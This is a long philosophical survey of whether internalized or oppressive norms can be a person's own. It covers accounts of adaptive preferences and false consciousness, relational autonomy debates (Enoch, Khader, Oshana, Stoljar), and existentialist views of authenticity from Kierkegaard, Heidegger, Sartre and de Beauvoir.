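The deferential wife could still be more autonomous, however. Friedman holds that choices like hers can pass the threshold for autonomy, but that people who altogether reject norms that devalue autonomy are more autonomous. This explains the conflicting intuitions about the wife quite well. We hesitate to overrule her because she passes the threshold, but we feel that something is missing because she is not far above it.

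Agnes makes the ranking look less plausible. She is above the threshold, but her vow puts obedience ahead of her own choices. She therefore seems to rank below a woman who left the same convent because her friends thought nuns were ridiculous, even though Agnes has thought about it far more. Friedman could say that the woman who left reflected less well, so the ranking holds only when other things are equal. But then it is unclear why rejecting subordination should count extra. It may give a person more choices later in life, but that doesn't affect whether her present values are her own.

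Walsh keeps the idea of degrees without ranking people by the content of their values. She asks how competent and open to other perspectives a person is when she acquires a commitment, while she maintains it and as she carries it into the future. In one of her examples, a woman treasures her own arranged marriage but would not want one for her daughter. Walsh concludes that the woman is alienated from the way her marriage began but now continues it autonomously. A Deferential Wife whose mother, priest and fiancé all told her the same thing at twenty might likewise become more autonomous in her deference by forty, if she came to know other kinds of marriage and chose hers again. Walsh admits that this method is messy and seldom gives a clear answer. It still seems better than Friedman's ranking, since it gives Agnes credit for what she has done.

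### Choosing to follow someone else's will

Garnett argues that the wife can be "autonomously nonautonomous". He compares her to a woman who has always dreamed of serving in the army and enlists freely in wartime. Military discipline strictly limits her autonomy, but she chose a life that includes it. In the same way, the Deferential Wife may choose her kind of marriage autonomously, while her choices within it follow her husband's will. In Garnett's terms, she then has second-order autonomy but lacks first-order autonomy. This makes the second of the three claims plausible about her choice of a way of life, while the third is true of her decisions within it. The norm that a wife should defer can be entirely her own, even though the decision to move to another city is really her husband's.

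Garnett thinks a fully self-authored life needs both kinds of autonomy. He describes a young man who longs to be an architect but takes over the family farm because his father tells him to and he believes sons should obey. Nobody forces him, and he never decides he was wrong, but he often thinks about the life he would have had. He is like a novelist who freely agrees to write to someone else's plot, so his life is partly "ghost-written".

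This also explains why answering questions well does not remove the problem. Garnett regards a person's failure to justify herself as only a symptom of deference, since some deferential people are clear about what they are doing. Others hide their deference, even from themselves. A wife may have an independent reason for everything she does, perhaps one that her husband supplied, and still act only because he wants her to. Over time she may reveal her deference by always finding a reason for whatever he wants.

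Agnes's position depends on why she obeys. If she trusts her superior's judgement about what God asks of her, she is more like the patient with an expert doctor. But suppose the superior says, "I think you would do more good in the hospital, but I want you in the school." If Agnes goes to the school only because the superior wants it, she is deferring to another person's will, and her choice of work is no more self-governed than the wife's choice of city. Agnes might well agree, since giving up her own will was the point of the vow.

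Garnett's answer also allows us to criticize the wife's upbringing without denying that her deference is her own. He doubts that we can treat the people who taught her to defer as ruling her from a distance, because they also taught her her other values. But he argues that parents who teach their daughters to defer to men do them some harm. If a daughter learns to defer, other people will direct much of her life. If she learns to want such a life but can't have it, she has to direct herself against her own wishes.

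## Internalized oppression and false consciousness as grounds for discounting values

Many critics of oppression think the harm done in teaching the Deferential Wife to defer should count for more than Garnett allows. They think the way she came to defer is a reason to discount her preference to defer, giving it less weight than usual in judging what is good for her or what her consent permits. The idea goes back to a Marxist question about why workers so often support the arrangements that keep them poor.

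### False consciousness and three grounds for discounting

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, used the term "false consciousness" in an 1893 letter to describe how a thinker can reason in good faith without knowing the real motives behind his reasoning. In 1923 the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács contrasted what workers think with what they would think if they fully understood their situation and class interests. Later writers usually use the term to mean sincerely accepting false beliefs that help keep one's own group subordinate. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, gives the example of a low-paid Walmart employee who bases his political choices on the belief that he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, although nobody in his family has ever gone to college.

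Marxists disagree about how much false consciousness explains. In *Marxism as Idealism?*, Suther replies to Roberts, who denies that oppressed people consent to their own domination. Roberts thinks the way a society organises production leaves them no choice. If Roberts is right about a particular worker, that worker submits because he needs the wages, so there is no distorted value to discount.

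In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss gave the notion an analytic form. He asked what could make a set of beliefs and attitudes ideological in a bad sense, and found three kinds of answer: something false in it, the function it serves, or the way it arose. Each can be a ground for discounting a value. Suppose that Elena, as a girl, stayed home from school to cook whenever her grandmother was ill, while her brother went to class, and that she grew up believing that a daughter's place is with her sick parents. A critic could say that

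- her value rests on a false belief, because she thinks women are naturally better nurses than men;
- it serves the people who instilled it, because it spares the men of the family the work; or
- injustice produced it, because her parents denied her the schooling they gave her brother.

Showing that a value rests on a false belief does the least to show that the value isn't the person's own. If Elena learned that her brother nurses just as well, she might still care about her father but drop the idea that she has to be the one at his bedside. Someone who corrects for her mistake gets closer to what she values. James Stacey Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that false beliefs do not make a decision less autonomous, contrary to a common assumption in health policy. Enoch thinks that false beliefs, and sometimes even ignorance, can make it less autonomous.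 A false belief about values is harder to correct for. If a woman believes that her worth lies in being a mother, little of the value she places on motherhood may remain once the belief is gone.

The function a value serves is weaker evidence of whose value it is. A nurse's devotion to her patients saves her hospital a lot of money in unpaid overtime, and the managers may encourage it for that reason, but it can still be what she cares about most. The fact that a value benefits the powerful also doesn't show that they produced it. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, pointed out that resignation among the poor usually suits their rulers, but that the poor may become resigned without their rulers' influence.

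A belief can have a disreputable source and still be true. Geuss's answer was that people could have acquired some beliefs only under coercion and would give them up if they realised this. This is close to Christman's test and has the same weakness, since people whose upbringing was thorough enough may keep their beliefs even after learning how they acquired them. Critics who want unjust origins to count regardless of what the person thinks need a further argument, which Enoch tries to provide.

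### Sour grapes, Vasanti and deformed desires

Elster also described how people can lose a desire without being taught to. In the standard example, a fox finds that he can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. His new preference is adaptive, meaning that it was formed by adjusting to restricted or unjust options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elster thought of this process as unconscious. The fox turns away from his desire because wanting what he can't have is unpleasant. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains himself to want less. He considered character planning more compatible with autonomy.

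It is easy to mistake a change of plan for an adaptive preference. Enoch imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She finds out that she lacks the talent to compose and takes up philosophy. She has always preferred philosophy to law, so her preferences have not adapted. Her preference is adaptive only if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music. She would then have changed her mind because wanting the impossible was painful, not because she learned anything about either career. Enoch compares this to believing, for money, that the number of stars is even. But he doubts that this kind of irrationality makes a preference less her own, and she may go on to love philosophy for fifty years.

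Martha Nussbaum's example is Vasanti, a poor woman in India who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Nussbaum reports that Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot once she left her own family and depended on a man. Vasanti differs from the fox because she may never have had a hopeful view of marriage to give up, since lifelong habit could have kept one from forming. She also never came to like being beaten, though her idea of what she could expect did adapt.

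Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, doubts that such cases usually involve altered preferences. Another of Nussbaum's subjects, Jayamma, hauls bricks at a kiln for less than men earn for lighter work, and she doesn't protest or waste energy on being upset. Nussbaum suggests that she has no sense of being wronged. Baber replies that Jayamma has seen how things go for women like her and correctly concluded that she has no chance of anything better, but would still gladly take a better job. Baber thinks the fox, too, would go for the grapes if they came within reach, although he deceives himself about his preferences.

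This is a useful corrective, though Baber infers what Jayamma is thinking from Nussbaum's account of her. Baber defines a preference as what a person would choose after due deliberation with all the relevant information, which makes it rather easy to find good preferences beneath resigned behaviour. Nussbaum also visited malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who showed no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme came to the village. They then protested to the local authorities. The protests fit both Nussbaum's view that the programme challenged entrenched preferences and Baber's view that it told the women what they could get.

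Ann Cudd's term "deformed desires" covers more than resignation. She argues that oppressed people can come to desire things that oppress them and to turn away from goods they would otherwise want. Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, adds that such desires can survive full information and sound reasoning. She therefore proposes a further test, on which a desire is irrational if it has features that a person who appreciated her own equal worth would reject. The Deferential Wife's desire would probably fail this test, but that would show at most that she is mistaken about her own importance, not that the desire belongs to someone else.

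Adapting to few options and absorbing an ideology can lead to the same conduct in different ways. Scarcity lowers what a person hopes for. An ideology gives her standards for judging herself, and she can absorb it even if she has plenty of options, as the fashion student apparently has. One way to tell the two apart is to widen the options. A woman who has merely adapted will probably leave once she believes she safely can, while a woman who thinks that good wives endure may see the same way out as a temptation. Vasanti both depended on her husband and had an idea of what women must put up with. She eventually left him and went back to her family, which suggests that having nowhere to go had been at least as important as the idea.

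### Stoljar on norms that nobody can follow autonomously

Stoljar's view that oppressive norms of femininity rule out autonomy rests on what she calls the feminist intuition, which she tested in a 2000 essay against the sociologist Kristin Luker's interviews with women seeking abortions. The women had freely had sex without contraception, although they could have got it. Luker argued that they had weighed real disadvantages and benefits, even though their behaviour looked irrational. Getting contraceptives meant admitting that they planned to have sex, and people looked down on women who did. A pregnancy might prove that they were fertile or lead to marriage.

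Stoljar agrees that the women reasoned well. She also thinks many of them could pass a procedural theory's tests, since they could reflect on their motives and may not have wanted to be rid of them. But some of the considerations mattered to the women only because they had absorbed certain norms, such as that women should not plan for sex or that bearing a child makes a woman more worthy. Stoljar holds that such norms are false, and that someone who has internalized one can no longer see that it is false. She concludes that a choice based on such a norm is not autonomous, even if the woman reasons sensibly from it.

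Stoljar's argument fits some of Luker's subjects better than others. A woman who avoids the chemist because the neighbours will gossip may think the neighbours are fools. She is complying with the norm, as Ruth does when she fasts, and the stigma is a penalty that other people impose on her. The argument applies to a woman who would think less of herself if she went. Even then, it relies on the claim that she *cannot* see that the norm is false. An interview is more likely to show that she does not see it, and Wolf had the same difficulty with JoJo.

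Enoch raises three objections to any theory that judges preferences by their content. First, if someone used unjust means to replace a woman's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences would still not seem to be hers. Second, whatever a preference's content, we can imagine circumstances in which a person could hold it autonomously. For example, a woman might go hungry out of pure love so that her husband can eat, in a society where nobody expects wives to do this. Third, the examples that make content seem important nearly always involve an oppressive background, and they are not convincing without it.

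A value's content is also a poor guide when an oppressed person acts on a value that no feminist would reject. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, discusses a university student who appeared in abusive pornography and said it made her feel strong, independent and in control. Martin calls this "thwarted autonomy". She thinks people discover what they value by expressing it in the ways their culture offers, and that this student's culture offered her a bad way to express a good value. If so, a critic can object to what the student did without discounting her wish for independence.

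### Oshana on constraint

Oshana puts the obstacle to autonomy outside the person's mind. According to Khader (2020) in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Oshana holds that an autonomous person can pursue goals that differ from those of people with power over her, has enough options that nobody can force her into caring for others, and has a wide range of rights. Oshana asks us to compare two women who endorse life as a submissive housewife through the same psychological process. One lives in a society that would let her leave, and the other does not. Oshana concludes that the first woman is more autonomous, although the two have identical minds.

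This is convincing about power. The second woman's husband may be kind and never stop her doing anything, but if she changed her mind she would still have to live as she does now. But this does not show that her value is not her own, because the first woman has the same value and came to it in the same way. The lack of an exit does affect the evidence. A woman's staying tells us something about what she values only if she could leave, so otherwise we would have to find out by other means.

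In 2014 Stoljar moved some way towards this position, arguing that autonomy requires the freedom to defy oppressive norms without suffering for it. Her newer view does not limit what a woman may choose, so it avoids some objections to her earlier one. It also makes autonomy rare, since few women anywhere have that freedom.

### Enoch's appeal to injustice

Enoch tries to explain why liberals, who care a great deal about consent, may still be suspicious of it. He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. One is sovereignty, or having the last word on a matter. The other, which he calls nonalienation, is living by one's own deep commitments and so being, to some extent, the author of one's life. Unlike Christman, he does not make nonalienation depend on how the person would feel. His main example is a woman in a community where wives commonly go short of food so that husbands and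 sons can eat more than they need. She prefers to go hungry and has no inner conflict about it.

Frankfurt and Christman would have to count this preference as hers. Enoch thinks her complete endorsement makes the case worse, because it may indicate how deep the oppression goes. He explains the problem by the preference's causes, not its content. Like Christman, he accepts that outside influence alone is not a problem, but he proposes that a preference falls short of full autonomy when unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights have shaped it. When she acts on such a preference, she lets the people who wronged her shape her life.

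Enoch limits this claim to cases where the injustice shapes the preference in an appropriate way. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano and the victim comes to love playing, the love is not suspect, because the injustice of the kidnapping had nothing to do with the appeal of the music. The loss of autonomy is greater when the injustice is more serious and when it played a larger part in causing the preference. A person can also make such a preference her own later, perhaps by understanding how it arose and still endorsing it. A preference that passes this test may still lack autonomy for other reasons.

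Enoch concludes that the usual reason for leaving people's choices alone, that they are writing their own lives, weakens or disappears when injustice shaped the preference behind a choice. He calls this conclusion dangerous. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, likewise takes the criterion to mean that such choices lose their usual protection against interference. Enoch does not think that this alone justifies interfering. The woman still has the final say over what she eats, and intervention often fails or does harm. If going hungry is the best option available to her, taking it away would add to the injustice.

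Enoch's criterion seems lopsided when applied to the hungry woman's brother, who grew up expecting to eat first. The arrangement that wronged her favoured him, so his preference passes Enoch's test while hers fails, although they learned both in the same household. Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, similarly compares a girl who has learned that women should not earn an income with a boy who has learned that he should. Something is wrong with the girl's belief, but Khader finds it strange to say that the difference between them is one of autonomy. Enoch can correctly reply that the brother's preference may rest on false beliefs about what men deserve, but that is a different ground for discounting it, and it would apply to his sister's preference as well.

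People who respond well to injustice also pose a difficulty. A man who suffered racist abuse as a boy may devote his life to fighting racism. The abuse shaped this commitment precisely because it was unjust, yet hardly anyone would call him a pawn of his abusers. Enoch could say that he has since made the commitment his own. A better reply is that the abuse gave him a reason and he responded to it, whereas the hungry woman's community taught her not to notice a reason she had. But this reply changes the theory. The objection to a preference would then be that someone prevented the person from judging for herself, which injustice often but not always does.

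### The Pirzadi women and Khader's objections

Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women, a community in India who are not hungry, live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They say plainly that this limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but also that it shows their modesty and gives them a higher standing than other Muslim women. Some of them live partly on income from a shrine that attracts visitors because of the women's visible purity, so they would lose money if the practice ended. The sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti called this kind of conduct "bargaining with patriarchy". Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes, and she would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment or outright coercion.

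The Pirzadi know what they gain and lose by veiling, unlike the veiled women in Bicchieri's example, who each follow a rule that they mistakenly think the others believe in. This is a strong reason not to infer the Pirzadi's values from their clothes. But they judge what they gain partly by the norm's own standards. They count modesty as an honour partly because their community taught them to. Narayan's minimal standard is a sensible guide for a state deciding whether to interfere. But it can't be used to determine whether that sense of honour is a woman's own, because any value that an unimpaired adult acts on without coercion would meet it.

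Khader criticises theories such as Oshana's, which make good social conditions part of autonomy itself. She argues that feminists want the concept of autonomy to serve at least two purposes: to describe a kind of character that helps people resist oppression, and to set limits to paternalism. To examine the first, she imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, watches her weight and asserts herself only indirectly, because she gets better cases when colleagues find her pleasing. If autonomy means using whatever brings success where she works, the theory implies that Lydia should carry on, subordinating herself and reinforcing the norm. If it means acting as an equal in a fair society would, she should stop, harming herself by giving up the promotions.

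On paternalism, Khader objects that such theories make oppressed people less autonomous than their oppressors by definition, which weakens the main principled argument against coercing them. The theories also suggest that new opportunities can make up for overriding someone's wishes, because they treat opportunity and self-government as parts of one good. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy doing her hair and the firm bans the styles she likes. The ban may give women as a group more options in the long run, but Lydia has lost something she cares about, and Khader wants a concept that captures this loss.

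Oshana replies that oppressive conditions, not the philosophers who report their effects, reduce people's autonomy. Humphries (2025) develops this kind of defence in *Defending Relational Autonomy*. He grants that relational accounts contain an ideal of how to live, but thinks it is too thin to be worrying. He argues that these accounts cannot license paternalism because they oppose the power relations it depends on. If they imply that many of us are less autonomous than we think, he considers that a problem with the world, not with the theory.

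Humphries has a good answer to the objection that the standard is high. His reply to the charge of paternalism is less complete, because officials can use the finding that a woman lacks autonomy without adopting the theory's opposition to power. Mackenzie, in *Relational autonomy*, suggests that analyzing autonomy along several dimensions may help resolve this problem. On her account, Lydia could do well at self-governance while her firm limits her self-determination, which includes her opportunities. Khader replies that this doesn't settle which dimension should take priority when a policy improves one and worsens another.

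Khader and McGill have argued that the sides in this debate are pursuing different projects, and this seems true of much of the debate. Someone who wants to record everything that oppression takes from people has reason to adopt a demanding concept, while someone who wants to stop officials from overruling people needs one that nearly every adult meets. But this difference does not settle whether an absorbed norm is a person's own. The bad practical effects of using a word are a reason to use it carefully, but they are not evidence about what someone values.

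### Respect and the right to diagnose

The people who diagnose false consciousness in others tend to be better off than the people they diagnose. Herr notes in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* that Western feminists have attributed the choices of women in poorer countries to false consciousness or adaptive preferences, and that the debate has recently focused on religious women. Khader gives the example of teenage girls who leave school to marry. An aid agency may assume that the girls have low aspirations and try to raise them, when the girls are actually avoiding violence at school or know that an educated girl in their town still can't find a job. If the agency then keeps a girl in school, she may lose her only route out of poverty.

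Khader also points to a tradition, especially among feminists of colour, which holds that oppression can make people unusually perceptive about the social world because they have to understand it to get by. They can still be wrong about themselves, but an outsider puzzled by someone's preference should first ask what that person knows that the outsider doesn't. Enoch largely agrees in practice. He thinks it is often very hard to tell whether someone has an adaptive preference or is making the best of bad options, and that the inquiry needed to find out may itself be morally unacceptable.

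Friedman and others make a stronger complaint, that it is disrespectful to call such women non-autonomous at all. Daventry answers that this complaint cannot help us choose between theories. It is wrong to deny that the women are autonomous if they are, but the theories disagree about whether they are. Every theory, including a content-neutral one, classifies some confident and thoughtful people as less than autonomous. Daventry also distinguishes having the authority to govern oneself from succeeding at it. A woman can have full authority over her own life, and so a claim to be free of interference, while falling short of a demanding ideal of self-government. Calling her non-autonomous also does not blame her. When Stoljar calls the choices of Luker's subjects non-autonomous, she criticises the society that brought them up. Daventry thinks it more patronising to tell an oppressed woman that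 she already has all the self-direction anyone could want.

These arguments rebut the charge that a demanding theory is disrespectful in itself, but they don't resolve Khader's practical worry, because Daventry's distinction protects people only when those in power observe it. A doctor who reads that a patient's wishes are "not autonomous" may not check which sense the writer meant.

### Bad or unjustly caused, but still one's own

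If a value had to be good to be a person's own, nobody would have bad values. Khader suggests that critics confuse whether a value is good with whether it is the person's own because they have come to rely on autonomy for all their moral criticism. A feminist can say that a norm is false, that it harms the women who follow it and that it helps to keep others down, without denying that it is their own. This also allows her to argue with them. Telling the Deferential Wife that her view of marriage is mistaken treats it as her view, which she could be persuaded to change, while dismissing it as only a product of her upbringing does not.

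An unjust cause is harder to set aside, because it does seem to affect what a preference permits others to do. Suppose the wife learned to defer from her husband, not her parents, because he sulked for weeks whenever she disagreed. He can't defend the move to a new city by pointing out that she was happy to go. But we can explain this without denying that her wish was real and her own. People should not benefit from their own wrongs, and he is relying on a preference he had no right to produce. This explanation gives no reason to object to a friend who helps her pack. Enoch would go further, since he thinks her consent may lack its full force no matter who wronged her. For that he needs the claim that the preference is not fully her own.

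His case of the hungry woman is the best support for that claim. If no desire of hers opposes going without food, a follower of Frankfurt has to say that the preference is hers. Enoch finds this depressing because it would mean that oppression had succeeded completely. The conclusion is depressing, but it could still be true. Enoch says that "alienated" would be an odd word for a woman with no inner conflict. He also presents his criterion as a condition for her choice to have the value of self-authorship, not as an account of what autonomy is. Her choice could lack that value even if the preference is hers in the ordinary sense, as something she cares about and would defend. In that case her community has taught her to care about something that is ruining her health, which goes further than imposing a rule on her from outside. To stop, she will have to change her mind about what a good wife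 does.

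## Existentialist accounts of conformity as inauthenticity

Enoch looks for the cause of the hungry woman's preference, while an existentialist would pay more attention to how she talks about it. She might say that wives eat last, as if this were a law of nature, or she might say that she eats last and intends to keep doing so. Like Christman, existentialists don't think that a norm is alien just because other people taught it. They care about how a person holds the norm now, and especially about whether she admits that living by it is something she does.

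### Kierkegaard and Heidegger on what "one" does

Søren Kierkegaard, a Danish religious writer, complained in the 1840s about the power of what he called "the public". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that many people had become mere place-holders in a society that levels possibilities down to the lowest common denominator. He applied this to religion too. According to the encyclopedia's *Existentialism*, he held that becoming a Christian takes a personal commitment that nobody can justify by argument, and has nothing to do with belonging to a congregation or obeying its doctrines. Two people could therefore recite the same creed in the same church, and only one of them might be a Christian in his sense.

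Martin Heidegger developed the complaint more systematically in *Being and Time* (1927). German speakers use "man" as English speakers use "one" in "one doesn't do that". Heidegger turned it into a noun, das Man, for the anonymous authority behind such remarks. People enjoy what one enjoys and are shocked by what one finds shocking, though nobody in particular tells them to. His word for authenticity, Eigentlichkeit, comes from "eigen" ("own"), so a more literal translation would be "ownedness".

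In Heidegger's account, das Man supplies the shared meanings that people need in order to do anything recognisable. A new teacher has to draw on existing ways of addressing a class, even if she combines them in her own way. Naomi couldn't fast for Yom Kippur if nobody had ever kept it, because she would only be going without food. But since there is always something that one does, das Man also lets people drift through life without taking their choices as their own. Heidegger calls this drift "falling", and he denies that it is a defect a more advanced culture could cure.

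Some interpreters add that most everyday behaviour is unowned, meaning that the person has neither owned nor disowned it. The neighbour who fasts only because it is that day of the year seems to be behaving this way. If his son asked why they fast and he insisted there was nothing to ask, he would be closer to disowning his choice.

Heidegger thinks that anxiety, more than reasoning, gets people out of this drift. Suppose Elena lies awake one night and finds that "good daughter" and "successful professional" both sound like descriptions of somebody else. She still can't invent a way of life from nothing, because other people will already have given a meaning to whatever she does next, whether she becomes the daughter who stays, the emigrant who sends money home or the black sheep. Heidegger's authentic person takes over one of these inherited possibilities and makes it her own, and she may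 go on living exactly as she did before.

Breaking with one's upbringing is poor evidence of authenticity. White (2015), in *Autonomy and Authenticity as Ideals of Agency*, describes a sister and brother called Conformist Carrie and Hipster Harry. Carrie likes whatever is in fashion, and she avoids chain restaurants because individuality is in fashion. Harry despises her taste and follows some of the same magazines to make sure he likes nothing too popular. White observes that people who reject an inherited way of life often adopt one that is even less their own.

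### Dreyfus and Olafson on whether conformity is unavoidable

The two roles of das Man are hard to combine, because if all meaning comes from what "one" does, it is not obvious how anybody could do more than conform. Christensen (2013) cites Hubert Dreyfus's reading, on which das Man is the source of all significance and explanations of why anything makes sense have to stop there. Some readers think this leaves no room for Heidegger's other claim, that people need not always live as das Man dictates. Frederick Olafson kept that claim by treating das Man as a distorted way of living with others, which people could in principle escape.

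Dreyfus has the better textual argument, since Heidegger says that das Man belongs to the "positive constitution" of human existence. But Olafson is right that Heidegger would have had little reason to describe authenticity if nobody could achieve it. One proposed solution is to distinguish the shared norms from the kind of self a person has when she lets them decide for her. An English speaker can't choose what her words mean, but she can decline to say what everybody says at funerals. Similarly, Naomi can't choose what a fast means in her community, but she can decide for herself whether to keep it. If this is right, people can avoid letting shared norms decide for them even though they have to rely on those norms.

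### Sartre's waiter

Jean-Paul Sartre gave a famous example of inauthenticity in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). A café waiter moves a little too quickly and precisely, bends forward a little too eagerly and takes a little too much interest in each order. Sartre concludes that the man is playing at being a waiter.

Sartre's waiter works in the café, and this is part of what Sartre calls his facticity, the given facts of his past, his body and his social position. His mistake is to try to be a waiter in the way that an inkwell is an inkwell, as if the role settled what he will do. He gets up at five because waiters do, although he could stay in bed and lose his job. At some level he knows he has this choice and hides it from himself, which is what Sartre means by bad faith. The public encourages him to do so. Sartre remarks that customers take offence at a grocer who daydreams, because they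 want him to be only a grocer.

Philosophy Break's *Sartre’s Waiter, ‘Bad Faith’, and the Harms of Inauthenticity* quotes the philosopher Skye Cleary, who says that a waiter can play at his role without bad faith, but is in bad faith if he believes that he is the role. Sartre may have been right that the waiter he described was in bad faith, but he couldn't have confirmed it just by watching him. Philosophy Now's *The Philosopher in the Cafe* suggests that the waiter may have been making fun of his customers. According to New Escapologist's *The waiter, revisited* (2013), Gary Cox defends the waiter as a model of authenticity, who throws himself into his situation with "ironical intent".

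People can also be in bad faith by denying their facticity. A man who left his parents' church at twenty may say that it has had no lasting effect on him, though he still can't enjoy staying in bed on Sunday mornings. Like the waiter, he deceives himself, but about his past rather than his freedom.

Sartre doubts that people can avoid inauthenticity through sincere commitment. He imagines someone who resolves to believe that a friend likes him and tries to make the belief as solid as an object. But the belief can't be that solid if he has to decide to hold it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Bell thinks such a person can still be honest if he acknowledges that he really holds the belief and that it is central to his life, but that he could give it up.

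### De Beauvoir's serious man

Simone de Beauvoir (1947), in *The Ethics of Ambiguity*, traces people's readiness to treat norms as facts to childhood, when the customs and values of adults seem as inevitable as the sky and the trees. An adolescent notices that adults hesitate and contradict one another, and he begins to ask why he must do as they do. He realises that these uncertain people made the rules and that he will now help maintain them. This realisation is a relief but also frightening, and many people respond by returning to their parents' values or adopting new ones that seem just as certain.

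De Beauvoir calls someone a serious man if he treats values as ready-made and hides from himself his own part in giving them authority. She compares him to someone who sends herself a love letter and pretends, while reading it, to have forgotten who wrote it. People can treat any values this way, so an engineer, a fashionable lady and a revolutionary can all be serious in this sense. Seriousness can have terrible results, as when a colonial administrator who has made an idol of his highway sacrifices the lives of local people to build it, because he thinks the highway has absolute value and their lives have none.

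De Beauvoir thinks that some adults are honestly "serious", meaning that they treat the values around them as given without deceiving themselves. People whom others have enslaved or kept in ignorance may have no means of criticising those values, and she does not condemn them for accepting them. She thinks they may even assert their freedom perfectly well within their situation. A person is at fault when liberation becomes possible and they decline to pursue it. She thought that many Western women of her time were in this position. The child has no say in his situation, she wrote, but the Western woman "chooses it or at least consents to it".

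### Women's submission and complicity

De Beauvoir developed this claim in *The Second Sex* (1949). Men treat women as the "Other", who exists only in relation to man, and girls learn to see themselves that way. Women also have less money, power and opportunity. But she adds that a man who treats a woman as the Other will find her deeply complicit. According to Vaccarino Bremner's summary in *On the Apparent Moralism of Simone de Beauvoir*, others only partly impose women's secondary status on them, and women also accept it and help maintain it.

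De Beauvoir's interpreters disagree about how these claims fit together. Susan James compares women's situation to slavery as seventeenth-century republicans understood it. On her reading, a person who depends on someone else's power comes to think and feel like a dependant, so women don't choose their complicity. Knowles (2019), in *Beauvoir on Women's Complicity in Their Own Unfreedom*, objects that nobody can be complicit in something she can't avoid. James's reading also leaves out the passages in which de Beauvoir describes women as actively embracing their position.

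Knowles looks to Heidegger for an explanation, because he says that people flee into das Man as well as fall into it. A woman's society offers her a few roles and presents them as her nature, which limits what she can imagine doing. But she also has a motive for accepting them that men share, since a ready-made role relieves a person of having to decide what their life is for. The roles also bring more ordinary rewards, such as approval, admirers and a rich husband. On this reading, women flee the burden of freedom by taking up the roles their oppression leaves them.

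Manon Garcia's *We Are Not Born Submissive* puts more emphasis on social conditions. In her reading of de Beauvoir, women consent to a destiny that social norms have already laid out for them more than they choose submission, partly because they have more to lose by being free than men do. The difference matters when we judge an individual. A woman who submits because she would lose her home if she refused may be making the kind of bargain Kandiyoti described, without deceiving herself. Knowles's account fits better where the woman could refuse without such a loss but insists that there is nothing to refuse.

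Knowles compares a housewife who thinks she is essentially subservient with a man who thinks he is essentially the head of his household. Both hide their freedom from themselves, perhaps to the same degree, but the wife is less free because her role allows her to do less. This comparison avoids the lopsided result that Enoch's criterion gives for the hungry woman and her brother. An existentialist can say that both may be evading responsibility for what they were taught, while their society has wronged only her.

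Interpreters also disagree about whether complicit women are at fault. Melo Lopes, in *Criticizing Women*, argues that de Beauvoir did criticise them ethically. Knowles applies her account to wealthy women who criticised the #MeToo campaign against sexual harassment, including the actor Catherine Deneuve. But a woman may reject a campaign's claims because she has thought about them and disagrees. To show that she is complicit in de Beauvoir's sense, a critic would need some evidence that she is avoiding the question.

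### Two observant believers

Hannah and Miriam both fit the description of an observant believer. They say the same prayers, keep the same fasts and cover their arms in July. Each has a teenage daughter who asks why they have to follow these rules. Miriam says they are religious and this is what religious people do. When her daughter points out that an aunt stopped, she changes the subject. Hannah says she learned the rules from her parents and could stop, but would lose most of her friends if she did. She keeps the rules because she believes God asks it of her, and she knows nobody else can believe it for her.

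Miriam fails the existentialist test, at least if this conversation is typical of her, while Hannah passes it without having changed any of her practices. Frankfurt could not easily distinguish them, because Miriam may be just as satisfied with her higher-order endorsement of the norm as Hannah is with hers. An existentialist thinks that Miriam endorses the norm while pretending that she had no choice to make about it.

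However, Miriam's faith may still be her own. De Beauvoir's comparison with the love letter suggests that it is, because the woman who reads the letter also wrote it. Sartre and de Beauvoir accuse people of bad faith because they hold people responsible for the values they live by. Miriam therefore already owns her norm in the sense that she is answerable for it, but she isn't honest about owning it, which is a fault in how she relates to her values. A five-year-old, or an adult who has never had any way of imagining another life, is different, because neither has yet had anything to be dishonest about.

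Hannah's belief in God raises another difficulty. Sartre and de Beauvoir deny that values exist before human beings give things value, and de Beauvoir's examples of serious people include members of the Christian Church. If believing in a divine command is enough to make someone serious, every orthodox believer is inauthentic, however honest she is. Kierkegaard thought otherwise. His model of faith is Abraham, who heard God tell him to sacrifice his son and had to act without being able to justify himself to anyone. Sartre later used the story to argue that if a voice speaks to me, I still have to decide whether it is an angel's. Hannah can accept this and still believe that the command comes from God. That should be enough to make her faith her own. She can admit that she is the one who trusts the voice without settling the separate dispute over whether values exist independently of people.

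### Which norms to take up

Critics complain that telling people to choose honestly doesn't help them decide what to choose. Hannah could leave her religion as honestly as she stays in it. Heidegger likewise describes a person who carries out her projects clear-sightedly, whatever they are.

De Beauvoir answers that freedom itself supplies some guidance. She argues that a person's projects have meaning only in a world that other people also interpret, and that only other free people can carry those projects on after her death. She concludes that anyone who wills her own freedom must will the freedom of others and help them achieve it. This requirement would rule out JoJo's way of life and the administrator's highway. But the argument seems to prove less than she wants. A tyrant may need a few free people to admire him and continue his work, but it doesn't follow that he needs his prisoners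 to be free.

Even if her argument succeeds, it leaves Hannah's choice open, since people can keep a fast or give it up without oppressing anyone. This gap is serious in a guide to living but matters much less in an account of ownership, which should allow different people to own different norms.

### The resolute fanatic

A more worrying objection is that someone could commit himself wholeheartedly to an atrocious cause. It is hard to dismiss because Heidegger himself joined the Nazi Party in 1933. His defenders can point out that resoluteness, as he describes it, differs from stubbornness because an authentic person holds herself free to take back a commitment as her circumstances change. The typical fanatic can't do this, because he treats his cause as beyond question.

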